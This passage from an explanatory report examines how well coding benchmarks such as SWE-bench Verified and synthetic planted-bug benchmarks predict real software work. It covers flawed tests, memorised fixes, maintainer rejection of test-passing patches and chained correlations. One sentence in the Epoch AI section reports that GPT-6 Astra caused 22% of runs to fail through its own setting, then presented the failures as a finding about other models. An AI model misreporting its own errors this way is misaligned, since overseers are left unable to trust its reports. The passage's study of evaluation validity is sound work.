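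The 82 flawed issues are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that nobody audited. OpenAI's audit could not establish the total because it covered only issues that a model kept failing, and tests that accept wrong fixes are more likely to be among the issues that models pass. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, has put the share of flawed issues lower, at 5% to 10%, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

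Issues that no model can pass don't affect how models rank, and neither do Breakpoint's hardest tasks. Flawed issues distort the ranking when some models pass them and others don't.

Some models pass issues that the engineers judged impossible. If all 82 of those issues were impossible, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%, yet Qwen3.8-Flash scored 97.0% in the *SWE-at-Scale* comparison. It failed only about 15 issues, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Either the engineers were too pessimistic about those issues, or the model used information that the issue reports don't contain.

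### Solutions the models had already seen

OpenAI has evidence that models sometimes have prior knowledge of details that the tests require but the issue doesn't explicitly state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

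OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about every issue, for 15 turns each, varying the prompts to draw out what the models had memorized. All three reproduced the published fix, or exact wording from the task, for at least some issues. Gemini 3 Flash did so for a Django issue when given only its ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them in its prompts, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI doesn't report how many issues each model had memorized, so we can't tell from this test how much memorization raised any model's score. SchrodingerRepo comes closer to measuring that by disguising the same issues.

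Strict tests and leaked solutions distort rankings more together than separately. Suppose model J fixes 90% of the 418 other issues and none of the 82 flawed ones, while model K fixes 85% of the 418 and has memorized enough solutions to pass half of the 82. J resolves 75% of the benchmark and K resolves 79%, so K ranks higher even though J is better at the issues that a model can solve from the information provided. If a synthetic benchmark correctly put J first, comparing it with SWE-bench Verified would make that ranking look wrong.

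OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports the audit, which covered the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

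This time the audit also checked for tests that are too lenient. The engineers found them in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents found them in 4.1%. The best model scored 80.3%, but a model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score only about 70%. Lenient tests may help explain the difference, and guessing and memorization could also explain it.

Overly strict tests are less of a problem for synthetic benchmarks that use planted bugs. When an issue leads to a new feature, the tests can refer to functions that don't exist yet, and a solver has to guess their names. A planted bug damages code that already worked, so the names the tests use are usually already in the project. Planting bugs doesn't fix tests that are too lenient, though.

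### Passing the tests and being accepted

Programmers on a shared project submit changes as pull requests (PRs), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them into the main copy of the code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to decide whether they would merge models' answers to SWE-bench Verified issues. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

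The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, or sets of code changes, from five models released in 2024 and 2025, along with 47 of the original human fixes. They were not told which patches came from people. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, and asked them to ignore any missing tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason.

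In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although all of them had originally been merged. METR treated this rate as a measure of how inconsistent reviewing is and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted is reported at 50%. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 points lower than test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

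The adjustment is based on 47 human fixes, so the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. An unadjusted rate of 34% would become 63% at the low end of that range and 43% at the high end. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but a large gap remains at either end.

Reviewers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which better instructions might fix. They rejected others for breaking something else or not solving the problem, faults the tests had missed. The gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so its large gap could be due to the project's standards or to that reviewer's.

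For choosing between models, their ranking matters more than the gap. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon, judged by tests | Time horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
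| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and joint last by the maintainers, who found its code quality substantially worse than the Claude models'. The two columns of time horizons have a rank correlation of 0.46, but with only five models the 95% interval runs from about -0.7 to 0.95. The horizons are also rough, because SWE-bench issues don't vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate. METR treats only the overall drop as a firm result. The table suggests that tests and maintainers may rank models differently, but testing this would take many more models.

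METR also had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that tests often reject correct fixes, because the two organisations asked different questions. OpenAI counts a test as flawed if it could reject a good patch, for example by demanding the wrong function name. A particular model's patch may fail such a test and still be wrong. METR's 27 issues were also not a random sample, and they are too few to rule out a true rate of wrongful rejection of nearly one in five.

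The models had one attempt and no reviewer comments to respond to, whereas people usually revise their work before a maintainer merges it. The results therefore don't show that these models couldn't produce acceptable code, and newer models may do better.

The gap matters for synthetic benchmarks because they too rely on tests. If a model has learned to write poorly written patches that pass, it will do well on both planted bugs and SWE-bench, so comparing the two scores won't show that maintainers would reject the patches.

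### Requests written the way users write them

The issue reports in SWE-bench are also unlike many of the requests that coding assistants receive. People write them for other developers and often include an example that reproduces the fault, while someone chatting with an assistant in a code editor may type a single sentence. Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025), in *Saving SWE-Bench*, studied records of how developers use a chat-based coding agent and rewrote benchmark issues in the same style. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, the TypeScript tasks in another public benchmark, and a private C# benchmark.

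The original versions of the benchmarks, which use formal issues, reportedly overestimate some models' abilities by more than 50% on the public benchmarks and by about 10% to 16% on the private one. These percentages are relative to scores on the rewritten requests, so a model that resolves 60% of the formal issues and 40% of the rewritten ones is overestimated by 50%. With the same 60% score on the formal issues, an overestimate of 10% to 16% would mean that a model resolves 52% to 55% of the rewritten ones. The larger figure applies to some of the models tested and isn't an average, and it doesn't mean that models fail half of what real users ask.

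The smaller effect on the private benchmark fits the idea that models recognise public issues by their wording, but the benchmarks differ in programming language and difficulty. A short message may also lower scores by leaving out something that the tests require. When SchrodingerRepo reworded issue reports but kept all the necessary information, resolve rates fell by no more than two points. If the same holds for the models in *Saving SWE-Bench*, missing information lowers their scores more than unfamiliar wording does.

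How much of that damage would occur in practice depends on the user, who can answer questions or notice that the first attempt was wrong and explain further. A benchmark that gives the model one vague message and grades the result with the original tests may therefore underestimate the model's usefulness, while one with very complete reports may overestimate it.

### What the scores are supposed to measure

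Whether any of these is a defect depends on what the benchmark is for. Vague requests are essential for testing how well a model assists programmers, but they interfere with testing how well it repairs a known fault. The ability a test is meant to measure is called its construct. Berndt and colleagues looked for a stated construct in the publications that introduced the nine coding benchmarks they studied, and found one for only two, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual. They had to infer the construct from the tasks for six others, and the publication for the ninth, FrontierSWE, contained too little information for that.

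Seven of the eight benchmarks that could be analysed report the share of tasks passed. Some also assess the code in other ways. Project maintainers write FrontierCode's tasks, and its score covers the quality of the model's tests and whether the model changed only what it needed to and followed the project's conventions. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. These criteria are much closer to what METR's maintainers were judging, although a language model does part of the marking.

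Berndt and colleagues argue that writing code that passes tests doesn't show that a model can understand requirements, design a system, review other people's code or maintain a program over time. They don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid, and they didn't systematically check what the benchmarks' makers had done to validate them.

They also found that only two of the seven benchmarks with usable data record how difficult each task is, and only four record its programming language. If a synthetic benchmark ranks models differently from a benchmark that lacks this information, it is hard to tell whether the planted bugs are the reason or whether one set contains more hard tasks.

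SWE-bench Verified isn't among the nine benchmarks in the three companies' reports. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three, and the descendants of SWE-bench appear only in Anthropic's. So if the only evidence for a synthetic benchmark is its correlation with SWE-bench Verified, it predicts a score that none of the three reports uses.

### Equal scores, unequal work

Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark results with their performance on tasks that its own employees do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and analysing data. For the benchmark results, it uses its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Graders check the models' output on the tasks against a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that a model could take over the task.

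Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. They warn that 65% is still a failure, since Epoch would reject or revise every one of those pieces of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models.

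The next round, in November, included both models' successors. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 was clearly more useful at Epoch than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, 17 points lower, although the two roughly tie on the index.

This shows that models with equal benchmark scores can differ in how well they do real work, but not how often they do. The comparison covers one pair of models in one workplace, and their predecessors had tied on the same kind of work. With so few tasks, the gap could also be partly luck. If the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points, and a 17-point gap is only a little over twice that.

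Much of the work isn't programming, and the index also covers more than programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164 on the whole index, but 164 and 167 on the software benchmarks alone. Close scores on a broad index can therefore hide a difference in the skill a buyer needs. A fairer test of coding benchmarks would compare the software scores with programming work.

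### One set of real bugs and another

Even a benchmark of real bugs with good tests is only one sample of real bugs. Before language models, most researchers tested automatic repair tools for Java on Defects4J. *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (Durieux, Madeiral and colleagues, 2019) ran 11 of these tools on the 2,141 bugs in Defects4J and four other collections, for a total of 23,551 repair attempts.

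The repair tools produced a patch that passed the tests for 47% of the bugs in Defects4J, but for only 10% to 30% of the bugs in each of the other collections. The tools' developers had used Defects4J while building and tuning them, and Durieux and colleagues suspected that the tools were overfitted to it.

Two of the other four collections aren't from real projects. IntroClassJava contains students' exercises, and QuixBugs contains 40 short programs from a debugging contest. But Bears and Bugs.jar come from open-source projects, so the type of program can't fully explain the difference in success rates. The comparison doesn't show how today's models would do on those bugs, and it concerns the tools' success rates, not their ranking. Still, a synthetic benchmark that had predicted the success rate on Defects4J exactly would have been badly wrong about Bears and Bugs.jar.

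### Two correlations in a chain

Anyone who uses a synthetic benchmark to predict real work by way of SWE-bench relies on two correlations. Call the correlation between the synthetic benchmark and SWE-bench r, and the correlation between SWE-bench and real work s. It is tempting to assume that if both are high, the synthetic benchmark must also predict real work well. But the correlation between the two ends of the chain can be as low as

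rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

and as high as the same expression with a plus sign. The reason is geometric. Researchers can represent each set of scores as an arrow, and the correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. If the synthetic benchmark is 26 degrees to one side of SWE-bench and real work is 26 degrees to the other, they are 52 degrees apart, and the cosine of 52 degrees is 0.62. If they are on the same side, they can coincide.

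| Both correlations in the chain | Lowest possible end-to-end correlation | Pairs of models in the right order at that correlation | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 71% | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 59% | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | -0.02 | 49% | 0.49 |

If both correlations are 0.7, which some researchers would call high, the synthetic benchmark may rank models for real work no better than chance. Its correlation with real work is certain to be positive only if r² + s² is more than 1, where r and s are the two correlations. The percentages assume normally distributed scores, as before, but the limits on the correlations don't, and they also apply to Spearman's rho.

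The last column gives the expected correlation between synthetic scores and real work if the parts of each that SWE-bench doesn't explain are unrelated. Assuming that they are unrelated needs a reason, and so does assuming that they are related. The correlation would be lower than the product in the last column if synthetic tasks rewarded something that hurts in practice, such as crude patches that pass the tests but annoy maintainers.

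Memorised fixes can raise a model's score on SWE-bench, but they don't help with a synthetic benchmark's newly planted bugs or with a company's private code. If memorisation were the main reason the synthetic benchmark and SWE-bench disagree, the synthetic benchmark would predict performance on private code better than its correlation with SWE-bench suggests, and perhaps better than SWE-bench does. A low correlation with SWE-bench is therefore weak evidence against a synthetic benchmark.

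Scores on rewriting deleted Django methods had a rank correlation of 0.77 with SWE-bench Verified scores across ten models. If SWE-bench Verified scores had a correlation of 0.8 with maintainers' decisions, a figure nobody has established, the correlation between rewriting methods and satisfying maintainers could be anywhere from 0.23 to almost 1, even before allowing for the small number of models. Narrowing this range would require measuring all three outcomes on the same models.

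### When a flawed criterion is good enough

METR says its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models. Its figures support this for models that differ widely in ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on more than twice as many issues as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its time horizon was also much longer when maintainers judged the work.

A large lead on a synthetic benchmark can be useful evidence even if the benchmark is only weakly linked to real work. If the synthetic benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with a real-world benchmark, and that benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with real work, a model that leads another by two standard deviations on the synthetic benchmark is better at real work 97% of the time when the end-to-end correlation equals the product of the two. At the lowest possible end-to-end correlation, it is better 87% of the time. Flaws in the real-world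 benchmark therefore rarely matter when ruling out a much weaker model, but they matter a great deal when comparing the leading models, which SWE-bench Verified can't reliably separate in any case.

Flaws in a benchmark also distort comparisons less when they affect all the models alike. Impossible tasks affect models roughly equally, as long as no model has seen the answers. The effects of memorised fixes and poor code quality vary more, because they depend on how each company trained its models. Comparing successive models from one company may therefore be more reliable than comparing models from rival companies, unless the company changed its training data or started to train for the benchmark.

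Researchers can reduce the problem by using several criteria with different flaws. If each criterion correlates at 0.8 with real work and their errors are unrelated, the average of two correlates at 0.88 and the average of three at 0.92. Averaging SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro would help much less, because all three take their tasks from past changes to software projects and grade solutions with tests. Adding a benchmark with tasks written from scratch, or a set of patches reviewed by maintainers, would help more.

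Even so, these benchmarks are a poor basis for forecasting how much work a model will get done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 50-minute tasks half the time when judged by tests, but only 8-minute tasks when judged by maintainers' standards. A company can estimate what share of a model's patches its programmers would accept by having them review a random sample. About 100 patches are enough to estimate that share to within ten percentage points.
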